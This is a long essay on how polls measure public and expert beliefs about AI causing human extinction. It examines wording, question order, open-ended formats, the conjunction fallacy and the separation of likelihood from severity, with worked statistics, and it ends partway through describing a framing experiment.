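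"Risk" is an awkward word for measuring likelihood because it can also cover severity. A patient might call a 5% chance of dying in surgery a significant risk, and a 5% chance of a parking fine a small one. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could therefore call the risk significant and still tell The Argument that extinction is unlikely. Politico's scale also has a middle option, "moderate", which may feel most comfortable to people who haven't thought about the subject. Without the 26% who chose it, the total falls from a clear majority to little more than a third.

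### Samples and dates

Chance explains very little of the difference between these polls. Yahoo/YouGov's margin of error was 3.1 points. Even if The Argument's was as large, the margin of error for the difference between the two polls would be about 4.4 points (3.1 × √2), far less than the 26-point gap.

The Argument surveyed only registered voters, but that can't explain the whole gap either. If 70% of US adults were registered and every unregistered adult thought AI was likely to cause extinction, the total among all adults would be 0.70 × 27% + 30%, or about 49%, still below Yahoo/YouGov's 53%.

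Respondents' experience with AI could also affect the totals, but the direction is unclear. In April 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools at least somewhat often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. An online sample with ten percentage points too many of the first group and ten too few of the second would overstate concern by about 2.6 points (0.10 × 26). But in the later comparison of Prolific users with a representative sample, the Prolific users had more experience with AI and saw less risk from it. Pollsters should therefore measure AI use rather than guess how it will affect their results.

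The dates of the polls matter more. Landymore reports that Politico's poll began days after a researcher quit Anthropic and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for AI companies to slow down together, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. Sputnik reports that two Anthropic employees had put the chance of AI destroying humanity within ten years at 10%. About half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who gave such warnings believed them, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

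CBS News and Quinnipiac published their polls later that month, so all three September results may reflect the alarm. Quinnipiac found that 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March, which suggests that general opinion of AI didn't change sharply. News about extinction could still have changed people's views on extinction, since such warnings have little to do with daily life.

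### Changing the questions that come first

Earlier questions in a poll can influence later answers by bringing an idea to mind. This may have happened in YouGov's large poll in early April 2023, in which 46% of US adults were concerned about AI ending the human race. They had just answered one question about AI becoming more intelligent than humans and another, about pausing AI development, that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity".

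Later that month, YouGov asked the question again but changed the questions around it. The new poll dropped the question about intelligence and moved the one about a pause to after the AI risk questions. It began by asking about human extinction from any cause, then presented AI as one of nine possible causes, including nuclear weapons, asteroids and alien invasion. People could also say that it was impossible for AI to end humanity, and those who did were not asked how concerned they were.

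| | First poll | Second poll |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 20,810 US adults | 1,000 US adult citizens |
| Very concerned | 19% | 18% |
| Somewhat concerned | 27% | 28% |
| Total concerned | 46% | 46% |

This is good evidence that the first poll's order didn't create the concern. YouGov adds that another company, Conjointly, got similar results with the same question. But the second poll had a margin of error of about three points, so it could have missed a small effect. YouGov also changed many things at once, and some of the changes may have cancelled out. For example, dropping the phrase about profound risks could have lowered concern, while several questions about the end of humanity could have raised it.

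The "impossible" option could not have changed the total as much, because only 10% chose it and most of them would presumably have said they were not at all concerned if YouGov had asked. But adding it addressed the complaint that the first poll forced people to accept that AI could end humanity.

Both polls asked nearly the same question about concern, with the same outcome and response format, so the result can't show how people would have answered if the question had used "threaten human survival" or "how likely".

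### Why AI can worry more people than extinction does

Near the start of its second 2023 poll, before mentioning any causes, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race. 43% said they were at least somewhat concerned, fewer than the 46% who later said they were concerned about AI ending it.

YouGov called this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more probable than a general one that includes it. If A is "humanity ends" and B is "AI is the cause", then

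P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

In the same way, a basement can't be more likely to flood from a burst pipe than to flood at all. People may get this wrong because a named cause gives them a story to picture, while the general question leaves them to think of the causes themselves.

A gap of three points is weak evidence by itself. Let b be the share of respondents who were concerned about AI ending humanity but not about extinction in general, and c the share with the opposite combination. The gap is b − c, and its margin of error is

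1.96 × √((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

If b was 13% and c was 10%, the margin of error for 1,000 people is 3.0 points, about as large as the gap. If b was 5% and c was 2%, the margin is 1.6 points, about half the gap. YouGov's totals don't show which pair of figures is closer to the truth.

The results for other causes are much clearer. Concern about nuclear weapons ending humanity stood at 66%, as did concern about a world war doing so. At least 23% of respondents (66 − 43) must therefore have been concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, but not about humanity ending. The gaps for pandemics (53 − 43 = 10 points) and climate change (52 − 43 = 9 points) were also larger than the gap for AI.

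Some of those people may not have made a mistake, because the rule applies to probabilities and YouGov was measuring concern. A person might accept without concern that humanity will eventually die out, yet be horrified by the idea of people destroying themselves with nuclear weapons. But the likelihood answers in the same poll showed a similar pattern, with more people expecting extinction from nuclear weapons alone than from any cause within a thousand years.

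The order of the questions could also have contributed to the gap. The general question came first, so people had been thinking about extinction for several minutes by the time they reached the causes. Asking a random half of the sample the general question last would show how much of the gap comes from naming a cause.

The same pattern may have recurred in March 2026, when YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. Because AI and nuclear weapons are both technologies, concern about technology should be at least as common as concern about either. But the 41% was lower than the 2023 figure for AI alone, and far lower than the 2023 figure for nuclear weapons. This comparison is only suggestive because the polls were three years apart.

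The 2023 poll also gives some idea of how many people express concern about any disaster a pollster names. A quarter were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity, and 10% were concerned about all nine causes the poll listed. If that 10% weren't distinguishing between causes, excluding them leaves 36% of respondents who were concerned about AI.

### Letting people name the danger themselves

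An open-ended question avoids suggesting AI as an answer. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults on Prolific to list the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. An AI model sorted the answers into categories, researchers checked its work, and Rethink Priorities weighted the results to represent the adult population. It compared the results with those of a 2023 YouGov poll in Britain that let people choose up to three causes from a list.

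| Cause | Named without prompting, 2024 | Chosen from YouGov's list, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemic | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroid or other cosmic event | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

The share of people who named AI was about half as large without the list, and this understates the difference. Nearly everyone in the open-ended survey gave three answers, while YouGov's respondents picked about two causes each, judging by its percentages. AI therefore made up about 3% of written answers (9/300), compared with about 8.5% of choices from the list (17/200).

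Rethink Priorities suggests two explanations. People may not think of extinction from AI until somebody mentions it, and then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but worry that it sounds silly, until they see it listed as a possible answer. In the first case, mentioning AI creates part of the opinion, but in the second it reveals an opinion that people already hold and that an open-ended question would miss. An anonymous online survey should reduce embarrassment, which makes the first explanation a little more likely.

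The 9% doesn't show how many people think AI could cause extinction. With only three spaces, someone who ranks AI fourth won't mention it. Someone who writes "nuclear war" might expect AI to start it. Rethink Priorities thinks the three-space limit could explain why supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to name AI most often. They were much less likely to name climate change, which left them a space for something else.

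Americans also seem to bring up AI on their own far less often than they express concern about it. When the Existential Risk Observatory asked for the top three causes of extinction by 2100, about 7% of US respondents and 11% of Dutch respondents named AI. Extinction from AI therefore looks like a minority concern that many more people will accept when a pollster raises it.

Results seem to vary much less when the question format stays the same. When YouGov gave Americans a list in August 2025, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. All three are within four points of the British results from two years earlier. By contrast, the British figure for climate change differed by 20 points between the list and the open-ended question.

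### Agreeing with a statement

Some surveys ask whether people agree with a claim. The AIMS survey, for example, includes the statement that AI is likely to cause human extinction. This format tends to raise totals because some people agree with almost any statement, either to be polite or to finish quickly.

A pollster can measure how many people agree with whatever they read by giving half the sample the opposite statement, that AI is unlikely to cause extinction. People who sincerely think extinction is likely will agree with the original statement and disagree with the opposite one, while people who agree with whatever they read will agree with both. The share who agree with the original minus the share who disagree with the opposite is therefore the share who agree with either statement. If 40% agree that extinction is likely, but only 28% disagree that it is unlikely, the format has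 added about 12 points. This assumes that nobody misreads the reversed statement, which is optimistic because "disagree that it is unlikely" is confusing.

Disagreement is also hard to interpret. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 40% and someone who thinks it is zero should both disagree that it is likely. "Strongly agree" could mean that extinction is very likely, or that the respondent is very sure it is more likely than not. Asking directly how likely extinction is, with answers from "impossible" to "certain", avoids both problems.

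Conditions in a survey question can also raise totals. A survey from the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. Suppose someone puts the chance of harm at 80% without safeguards and 20% with them, and thinks the two situations are equally likely. Their overall estimate is 50%, but they can truthfully answer "very likely" because the question covers only the situation without safeguards. "Significant harm" is also much milder than extinction, so this result doesn't measure how many people expect AI to kill everyone.

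### What happened when AI researchers read different wordings

Wording also affects how experts answer. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and randomly gave each of them one of three questions about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The group's *FAQ* lists the wordings.

| Cause in the question | Time horizon | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
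| Future AI advances | None | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | None | 10% |
| Future AI advances | 100 years | 5% |

Losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could cause extinction, so the second probability shouldn't be higher than the first. Each researcher answered only one version, so none contradicted themselves. But random groups should hold similar views on average, so the wording probably made a difference. As in YouGov's poll, naming a more specific danger seems to have made it feel more likely.

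The jump from 5% to 10% may exaggerate the effect. People usually give round numbers, so the median can double when very few change their answers. Chance could explain so few changes, though AI Impacts' 2022 survey also had a median of 10% on one question and 5% on the others.

Some researchers objected to the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who read the survey and declined to take part. Dietterich argued that asking for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. For some questions, respondents also had to assume that somebody will eventually build machines that outperform humans at every task, an assumption not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part but regretted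 it because the survey didn't explain how extinction would happen, what the AI could do or when it would exist.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. The AI Impacts FAQ adds that the invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. It also says that about 95% of people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because of the extinction questions, and that half of the respondents considered everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction.

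These are good answers to the worry that only alarmed researchers took part. A rough calculation supports them even if other researchers declined for the same reason as Dietterich. Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took the survey, and a tiny informal poll suggested that perhaps 10% of the rest, or 8.5% of everyone contacted, declined because of their opinions. If all of them would have given the lowest answers, and the other non-respondents resembled the people who took part, the median for everyone contacted would sit at about the 45th percentile of the actual answers, since (50 − 8.5) / 91.5 = 0.45. According to AI Impacts, the answer at that percentile is still 5%.

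But the defences don't fully answer Dietterich's objection, which is about what the question suggests to respondents. AI Impacts points out that researchers who had thought little or not at all about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. That shows enthusiasts weren't responsible for the result, but it is also what we would expect if people without a view based their answers on what the question suggested. AI Impacts acknowledges that researchers' predictions often change with the framing, and that it isn't clear which outcomes they had in mind.

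Polls of the public are open to the same objection, and YouGov's second 2023 poll is the best available evidence against it. People could reject the idea that AI could end humanity before they were asked how concerned they were, and the total stayed at 46%. But asking about a danger can still make it seem worth taking seriously, even when people can answer "impossible."

### Does the worry survive any wording?

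One interpretation is that pollsters create the totals. On this view, people have a vague unease about AI, and whether it is recorded as 9%, 27% or 73% depends on the question. Another is that the worry is real, because some of it appears however pollsters ask. Polls about AI in general best support the second interpretation. Americans leaned negative in all five of these polls in 2026.

| Poll | Negative answer | Positive answer |
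|---|---|---|
| NBC News, February–March | 57% say costs outweigh benefits | 34% say the opposite |
| Economist/YouGov, March | 47% expect mostly or entirely negative effects on society | 16% expect mostly or entirely positive effects |
| YouGov, March–April | 46% expect negative effects on society | 31% expect positive effects |
| Pew Research Center, June | 52% are more concerned than excited | 9% are more excited than concerned |
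| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | 53% expect more harm than good in daily life | 34% expect more good than harm |

The NBC figures come from The Washington Times (2026) and the Pew figures from Pew Research Center. Although the questions cover costs, feelings, society and daily life, the negative answers differ by only 11 points, compared with 25 for the positive answers.

The two YouGov polls show why positive totals vary more than negative ones. In early March, YouGov (2026) offered "equally positive and negative" as an option, and 27% chose it. A few weeks later, YouGov offered "neither positive nor negative", which 17% chose, and changed its positive options from "entirely" and "mostly" to "very" and "somewhat". The positive total nearly doubled, from 16% to 31%, while the negative total fell by one point. People who see some good in AI seem to switch between mild approval and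 the middle option depending on the options offered, while people who dislike AI still answer negatively.

In a Bentley University and Gallup poll reported by Semafor, nearly four in ten US adults said AI does more harm than good, well below Quinnipiac's 53%. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of earlier surveys, found mixed evidence on whether people were more positive or negative, though it suggested that expectations might lean towards concern. The negative majority in some polls may therefore be fairly recent.

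People can dislike AI without expecting it to kill everyone. In the March 2026 YouGov poll, most people who had never used AI expected it to have mainly negative effects on society. Yet in a 2023 poll, people who never used AI tools were much less concerned than frequent users about AI ending humanity. The three-year gap weakens the comparison, but if both patterns still hold, the people most negative about AI in general are not those most afraid of extinction. People can also be hostile to AI because of jobs, privacy or dishonest companies. Quinnipiac found that 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing harm on their own.

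The evidence suggests that public worry about AI and extinction is real, but the polls don't measure it precisely. YouGov found the same level of concern after changing the surrounding questions, and some people named AI without prompting in open-ended surveys. But the totals depend on how the question is worded. In the finding that 63% of Americans see at least a moderate risk, the words "at least moderate" matter as much as the number.

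A pollster could measure the effect of wording directly by randomly varying the verb ("could" or "will") and the outcome ("threaten human survival" or "cause human extinction"), and giving everyone the same answer options. Four groups would cover every combination, and each comparison could use the whole sample. To keep the margin of error for a difference between two halves at five points, each half needs n people, where

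1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 / n) = 0.05

This gives about 770 people per half, or 1,540 in total. Weighting with a design effect of 1.67 would raise the total to about 2,570, which is fewer people than The Argument surveyed to get its 27% figure.

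## Checking whether people's answers keep the three apart

Asking people about both likelihood and severity can show whether they treat the two as different things. Zhang and Dafoe asked about both in their 2018 survey, for AI and fourteen other global risks. On average, people distinguished between how likely a risk was and how much damage it would do. But a careful minority could produce that pattern, so the averages don't show how many people keep the two apart.

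### Fifteen risks, each rated twice

Each respondent considered five risks picked at random from the fifteen. They first chose the likelihood of each risk "happening globally within the next 10 years" from seven bands, from less than 5% to more than 95%. They then rated how large the negative impact would be if it did happen, from minimal (0) to catastrophic (4). The Center for the Governance of AI gives the question wording in *Appendix B* and the averages in *Appendix C*.

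| Risk | Likelihood | Impact (0–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters | 69% | 2.87 |
| Cyber attacks | 68% | 2.85 |
| Extreme weather | 65% | 2.73 |
| Conflict between major countries | 60% | 2.68 |
| Terrorist attacks | 60% | 2.62 |
| Large-scale involuntary migration | 57% | 2.65 |
| Global recession | 56% | 2.61 |
| Failure to address climate change | 56% | 2.25 |
| Failure of regional or global governance | 55% | 2.46 |
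| Water crises | 54% | 2.90 |
| Food crises | 52% | 2.76 |
| Spread of infectious diseases | 50% | 2.69 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 49% | 3.04 |
| Harmful consequences of AI | 45% | 2.29 |
| Harmful consequences of synthetic biology | 45% | 2.33 |

The correlation coefficient r measures how closely the two columns move together, from −1 (perfectly opposed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (perfectly matched). If L is a risk's likelihood, S its impact, and L̄ and S̄ the averages over all fifteen, then

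r = Σ(L − L̄)(S − S̄) / √(Σ(L − L̄)² × Σ(S − S̄)²)

The average likelihood is 56.1% and the average impact is 2.65. AI is 11.1 points below average on likelihood and 0.36 below on impact. Multiplying these differences adds about 4.0 to the numerator of the correlation, r. Weapons of mass destruction are 7.1 points below average on likelihood but 0.39 above on impact, so they subtract about 2.8. The fifteen contributions add up to 9.74, and dividing by the denominator, 24.18, gives r = 0.40.

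That is a moderate correlation, but it depends heavily on a few risks. It falls to 0.07 without AI and synthetic biology, and rises to 0.62 without weapons of mass destruction. If we treat the fifteen risks as a sample of all those a pollster might have listed, the 95% interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.76.

The ratings for weapons of mass destruction are the best evidence that people distinguished likelihood from impact. These weapons had the highest average rating for impact and nearly the lowest for likelihood. If everyone had answered both questions from the same sense of dread, the weapons would have ranked about the same on both.

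People could separate likelihood from impact and still place AI low on both scales, because the impact question also asked about "the next 10 years". Someone who expects AI to be harmless until 2040 and catastrophic afterwards could truthfully give low answers to both questions. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that Americans may worry about advanced AI in the long run without expecting harm within a decade. In the same survey, 12% thought that high-level machine intelligence would be extremely bad, possibly causing human extinction.

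People's impact ratings may also partly reflect how likely they think the harm is. The survey described the AI risk as one that "causes widespread harm to humans, the economy, and the environment", yet 22% of respondents said its impact would be minimal or minor. Perhaps they meant that the harm probably wouldn't happen.

Zhang and Dafoe suspected something similar after asking how important it was for governments and technology companies to manage various AI problems. People rated AI failures that kill at least 10% of humanity at 2.47 out of 3, and AI systems that act against their users' values, for example by physically harming people, at 2.55. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that people had marked down the deadlier problem because it seemed less likely, and thought the same might have happened with the impact ratings. The difference is small, though, and importance isn't the same as severity,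 since people may also consider whether governments can do anything.

We also shouldn't take the likelihoods literally. They add up to 841%, so the average respondent expected about eight of the fifteen risks to happen within ten years, even though the survey defined a global risk as one that could significantly harm at least a tenth of the world's population. Zhang and Dafoe think people may have kept their answers close to the middle band, 40–60%. That would distort the percentages more than the order of the risks, and the correlation depends mainly on the order and spacing.

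### What averages hide about individuals

Suppose half the public dreads everything and gives every risk an 80% chance and a "severe" impact, while the other half gives every risk a 20% chance and a "minor" impact. Nobody is distinguishing between likelihood and severity, but every risk has the same average likelihood and the same average severity, so the averages show no relationship between the two. Now suppose everyone agrees, after careful thought, that cyber attacks are both likelier and worse than food crises, and that food crises are both likelier and worse than AI. Average likelihood and average severity would be strongly correlated across the risks, even though nobody had confused the two.

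To tell these cases apart, an analyst can split each answer into parts. If person i rates the likelihood of danger j, then

Lᵢⱼ = m + aᵢ + bⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here m is the overall average, a is how far this person tends to rate everything above or below m, and b is how far people in general rate this danger above or below m. The remainder, e, is this person's particular view of this danger. Severity ratings split the same way, so there are three correlations to look at.

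| Parts compared | What a strong correlation would mean |
|---|---|
| b for likelihood and b for severity | The public sees the likelier dangers as the worse ones |
| a for likelihood and a for severity | People who rate everything as likely also rate everything as severe |
| e for likelihood and e for severity | People who find one danger unusually likely, by their own standards, also find it unusually severe |

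The 0.40 figure compares only the b's. The e's are the most useful for AI because they exclude both a person's general gloominess and the danger's general reputation. Zhang and Dafoe's raw data could provide a rough estimate, since every respondent rated five risks.

### Likely but not worrying

YouGov's second poll of April 2023 lets us compare likelihood with concern. Every question was about the end of humanity, so the basic severity was the same for every cause. YouGov published totals for both likelihood and concern for six of its nine causes.

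| Cause of extinction | At least somewhat likely | At least somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 70% | 66% |
| World war | 67% | 66% |
| Act of God | 62% | 42% |
| AI | 44% | 46% |
| Global inability to have children | 36% | 31% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 25% |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.90, or 0.99 without the act of God. Apart from that one cause, the dangers ranked in almost the same order whether people were asked about concern or likelihood.

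Answers to the two questions can still differ. At least 20% of respondents (62 − 42) thought an act of God was likely to end humanity but weren't concerned about it. Some may welcome it on religious grounds, or see no point in worrying about something nobody can prevent. For AI, slightly more people were concerned than thought extinction was likely, which is reasonable because a 10% chance of extinction is unlikely but still worth worrying about.

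Most people also distinguished between the nine causes, with 73% concerned about some but not others, 10% about all and 17% about none. Most respondents therefore did not feel a uniform dread of extinction, though they could still have felt a separate dread about each cause.

Concern differed more by age than perceived likelihood did, at least in percentage points. Among adults under 30, 62% were concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 29% of people aged 65 and over, a gap of 33 points. When asked whether it was likely within a decade, 30% of the younger group and 13% of the older group thought so, a gap of 17 points. YouGov concluded that young people's greater concern didn't come only from a greater expectation of extinction.

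That conclusion depends on how we measure the gap between young and old. As a ratio, the gap in concern (62/29, or 2.1) is slightly smaller than the gap in likelihood (30/13, or 2.3). Comparing odds again supports YouGov's conclusion, because the odds of being concerned are 4.0 times as high among the young (62 to 38) as among the old (29 to 71), while the odds of calling extinction likely are 2.9 times as high. The question about concern also gave no date, unlike the question about likelihood.

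Among young people, 60% were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of people aged 65 and over. YouGov found no age difference in concern about nuclear weapons or world war, so young people weren't simply more willing to report worry of any kind.

### How a feeling could shape every answer

The psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues argued that people often judge a risk by how they feel about it, a shortcut they called the affect heuristic. On this account, someone who dislikes AI may call a catastrophe likely, imminent and terrible without considering its probability, timing or severity separately. The heuristic would also explain why people who see a technology as risky tend to see it as of little use, even though many dangerous technologies are very useful.

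Probability neglect, a term from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is more specific. When an outcome provokes strong emotion, people focus on how bad it would be and pay little attention to its probability. The standard evidence is an experiment from 2001 in which Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid either losing $20 or receiving a painful electric shock. The median prices were:

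| | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The probability was 99 times as high in the second column. People would pay 18 times as much to avoid losing the money, but only 1.4 times as much to avoid the shock. If people respond to extinction as they do to the shock, a respondent who puts its chance at 1% may be nearly as concerned as one who puts it at 99%, and a poll about concern will be a poor measure of how likely respondents think extinction is.

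YouGov's results suggest that people don't completely neglect probability. If they had considered only the outcome, they should have been as concerned about aliens ending humanity as about nuclear weapons doing so, but 25% were concerned about aliens and 66% about nuclear weapons. People may distinguish between events that could happen and those that almost certainly couldn't, while ignoring the difference between a 2% chance and a 20% chance. The affect heuristic could also explain the figures, if nuclear war frightens people more than aliens do and that fear raises both answers.

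Psychological distance could make people's judgments of probability and severity depend on timing. An event can feel distant because it is far in the future, far away, likely to happen to other people, or hard to imagine happening at all. According to the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, an event that is remote in one of these ways tends to seem remote in the others. A catastrophe in 2100 might therefore seem less likely, and less relevant to one's own life, simply because 2100 is a long way off.

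Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction haven't mobilised the public, partly for lack of "self-referential anchors", meaning links to a person's own life. They contrast extinction with nearer harms such as losing a job. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, an advocacy group.

Ordinary surveys can't easily test whether distance in time or place affects people's judgments. Zhang and Dafoe found that Americans thought eleven of thirteen AI problems were more likely to affect large numbers of people around the world than in the US, usually by two to four percentage points. Because the world includes the US, the global figure should be higher even if Americans don't assume that bad things happen elsewhere. Experiments that ask randomly assigned groups about different dates or places are a better test.

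### Rating many AI scenarios

More recent studies ask people to rate a range of AI outcomes on several scales. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues gave each of 1,100 German adults fifteen statements, chosen at random from 71, about what AI will do in ten years. Participants rated how likely each outcome was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether it was positive or negative overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100% to +100%.

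| "In 10 years, AI …" | Likelihood | Personal risk | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | +67.7% | +68.4% | −66.1% |
| administers justice in legal matters | −28.7% | +64.6% | −43.3% |
| decides on hiring, promotions, and terminations | +24.5% | +58.0% | −45.5% |
| destroys humanity | −19.8% | +42.3% | −43.4% |
| is humorous | −18.0% | −22.5% | +9.6% |

People rated AI destroying humanity as less risky to themselves than AI making hiring decisions. If they took "risk" to mean severity, they should have rated the end of humanity highest. If they took it to mean likelihood combined with severity, they should still have rated it above AI judges, which they considered even less likely. About 232 people rated each statement, so chance can't explain a gap of 22 points. Perhaps people took the question to mean "how risky would it be to let AI do this?", which makes sense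 for courts and hiring but not for destroying humanity.

The word "risk" therefore seems to measure severity poorly. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) used the same 71 statements but asked people how much personal risk they would face if each statement came true, which is closer to a question about severity. It had only 52 German and 60 Chinese participants, recruited through personal networks. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how likely they found the statements, but the Germans saw more risk and gave much lower ratings for overall value. At least in these groups, people could disagree about whether AI is good without disagreeing about what it will do.

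In the larger German survey, people's ratings of likelihood had little connection with their ratings of risk. The correlation was 0.15 across the 71 statements, which wasn't statistically significant, and 0.21 across people. Brauner and colleagues inferred that the "felt distance" of a development doesn't affect how risky it seems. But people rated likelihood only for the next decade, so a low rating could mean that they expected the development later or not at all.

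*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compared the same German public with 119 academic AI experts. These are correlations across people, using each person's average ratings:

| | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood and risk | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Likelihood and benefit | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Risk and benefit | −0.64 | −0.30 |
| Benefit and overall value | 0.87 | 0.71 |

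The public's ratings of risk, benefit and value look like versions of a single attitude, as the affect heuristic predicts. The experts separated the three ratings more. Some of the correlation between risk and benefit may come from the study's design, since a person who happened to get fifteen alarming statements would report high risk and low benefit, but that was equally true for the experts.

The low correlation between likelihood and risk doesn't show that this general attitude has no effect on how likely people think a catastrophe is, because the averages may hide the effect. The 71 statements include good outcomes, such as better health, as well as bad ones. Someone who dislikes AI might overestimate the chance of the bad outcomes and underestimate the chance of the good ones, and the two errors would cancel out in that person's average.

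Participants also barely distinguished risk to themselves from harm to society. Their ratings of how harmful each development would be to society correlated so closely with their ratings of personal risk (0.93) that the researchers dropped the societal ratings.

Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked only about harms, to avoid mixing good and bad outcomes. In October 2023, 396 US registered voters and 118 AI experts rated the likelihood and impact of eighteen AI risks over "the next decade or two". Both groups rated dystopia, the collapse of civilisation and extinction as much less likely than economic and ethical risks such as lost privacy, but higher in impact. This is probably the best evidence that people can separate likelihood from severity when they think about AI, because dread alone would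 have moved both ratings in the same direction.

The voters rated both likelihood and impact higher than the experts did. They may have had a general fear of AI, or they may have sincerely thought it would be more powerful.

The study also correlated the likelihood ratings of different risks with one another, and did the same for impact ratings, to see which risks went together. Among voters, the impact rating for an AI takeover of government correlated at 0.74 with that for civilisational collapse and at 0.66 with that for extinction. The second figure is odd because a correlation requires variation, so some voters must have rated the impact of extinction below the maximum. They may have given it a lower rating because they thought it unlikely, or left the slider at zero, where it started on both scales.

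Voters' likelihood ratings formed more clusters than the experts' did. For example, voters who thought a financial meltdown was likely also tended to expect catastrophic risks. A general fear of AI would explain this, but so would a belief that one disaster leads to another. To distinguish these explanations, an analyst could use the study's public data to test for a correlation between finding extinction unusually likely and finding it unusually severe.

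### Adding the answers together

Some researchers combine questions about different harms into one score. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) averages agreement, from 1 to 7, with four statements: that AI is likely to cause extinction, and that AI or robots may harm the respondent, people in the US, and future generations. A person who gives extinction a 7 and the other three a 3 scores 4, and so does a person who gives extinction a 1 and the other three a 5. The score may predict support for regulation well, but it can't show whether someone expects extinction.

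Researchers usually justify such scores with Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer a set of questions. For k questions with an average correlation of r̄ between them (and similar variances),

alpha = k × r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) × r̄)

*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.92 for five ratings of AI's future impact, on jobs, healthcare, public safety, education and quality of life. This implies an average correlation of about 0.70 between any two ratings, so one rating accounted for about half the variation in another (0.70² = 0.49). That suggests a strong general attitude to AI. But alpha also rises with the number of questions. With twenty questions, an average correlation of only 0.37 would give the same alpha, so a long questionnaire can have a high alpha even if people hold fairly distinct views about each danger.

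Another approach is to look for groups of people with similar patterns of answers. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) does this with a Pew Research Center survey, using latent class analysis. If a survey asked about likelihood, timing and severity, the same method could identify people who think a catastrophe is unlikely but terrible. An average score would place these people in the middle.

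### When overlap is reasonable

People should worry more about disasters that are more likely, sooner or more severe. *Perception of AI-induced occupational replacement risk and withdrawal behavior*, a study of workers who fear losing their jobs to AI, defines perceived risk as a judgement that combines likelihood with severity, and distinguishes it from AI anxiety, a general emotional reaction.

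Even people who keep likelihood and severity perfectly separate will therefore give answers about concern that overlap with both. Suppose a person's concern C is the chance P multiplied by the severity S, so that

log C = log P + log S

Suppose people's concern (C) is the likelihood they assign to an event (P) multiplied by its severity (S). If log P and log S vary equally across people and are unrelated to each other, the correlation between log C and log P is 1/√2, or 0.71. If concern also depends equally on how soon the event is, and timing is unrelated to the other two, the correlation is 1/√3, or 0.58. Careful respondents would therefore produce a strong correlation between concern and likelihood, so such a correlation isn't evidence that they confused the two.

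A correlation between likelihood and severity is more suspicious, because neither is supposed to include the other, but it can still have a good explanation. Someone who expects AI to become far more capable than people may conclude for that reason that a catastrophe is likelier, sooner and worse. A survey can check this by asking how capable people expect AI to become, then testing whether likelihood and severity are still correlated among those who give the same answer.

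Asking about dangers unrelated to AI also helps. If a person rates both likelihood and severity high for AI but not for asteroids or pandemics, a general tendency to expect the worst can't explain the AI ratings. The severity question should specify that the event has happened, and leave out the word "risk". Sliders shouldn't start at zero, and likelihood and severity should appear on separate pages, with a random half of the sample rating severity first.

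## Experiments that change one element and watch the others

A one-time survey can show that people's answers about likelihood, timing and severity are correlated, but not whether changing one belief changes another. To test that, researchers need framing experiments whose texts differ in only one respect. They have varied the date when AI arrives and the kind of harm it does, though most of these experiments concern job losses and other harms far milder than extinction.

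### Moving the date

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people worry more about AI when they read that it will arrive sooner. They randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups, according to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Three groups read that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and the control group read no date.

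UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes the texts, in which experts predicted that AI and robots could replace workers such as software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, and how sure they were. They also rated how much they worried about job loss and how strongly they supported policies such as a universal basic income, limits on automation and money for retraining.

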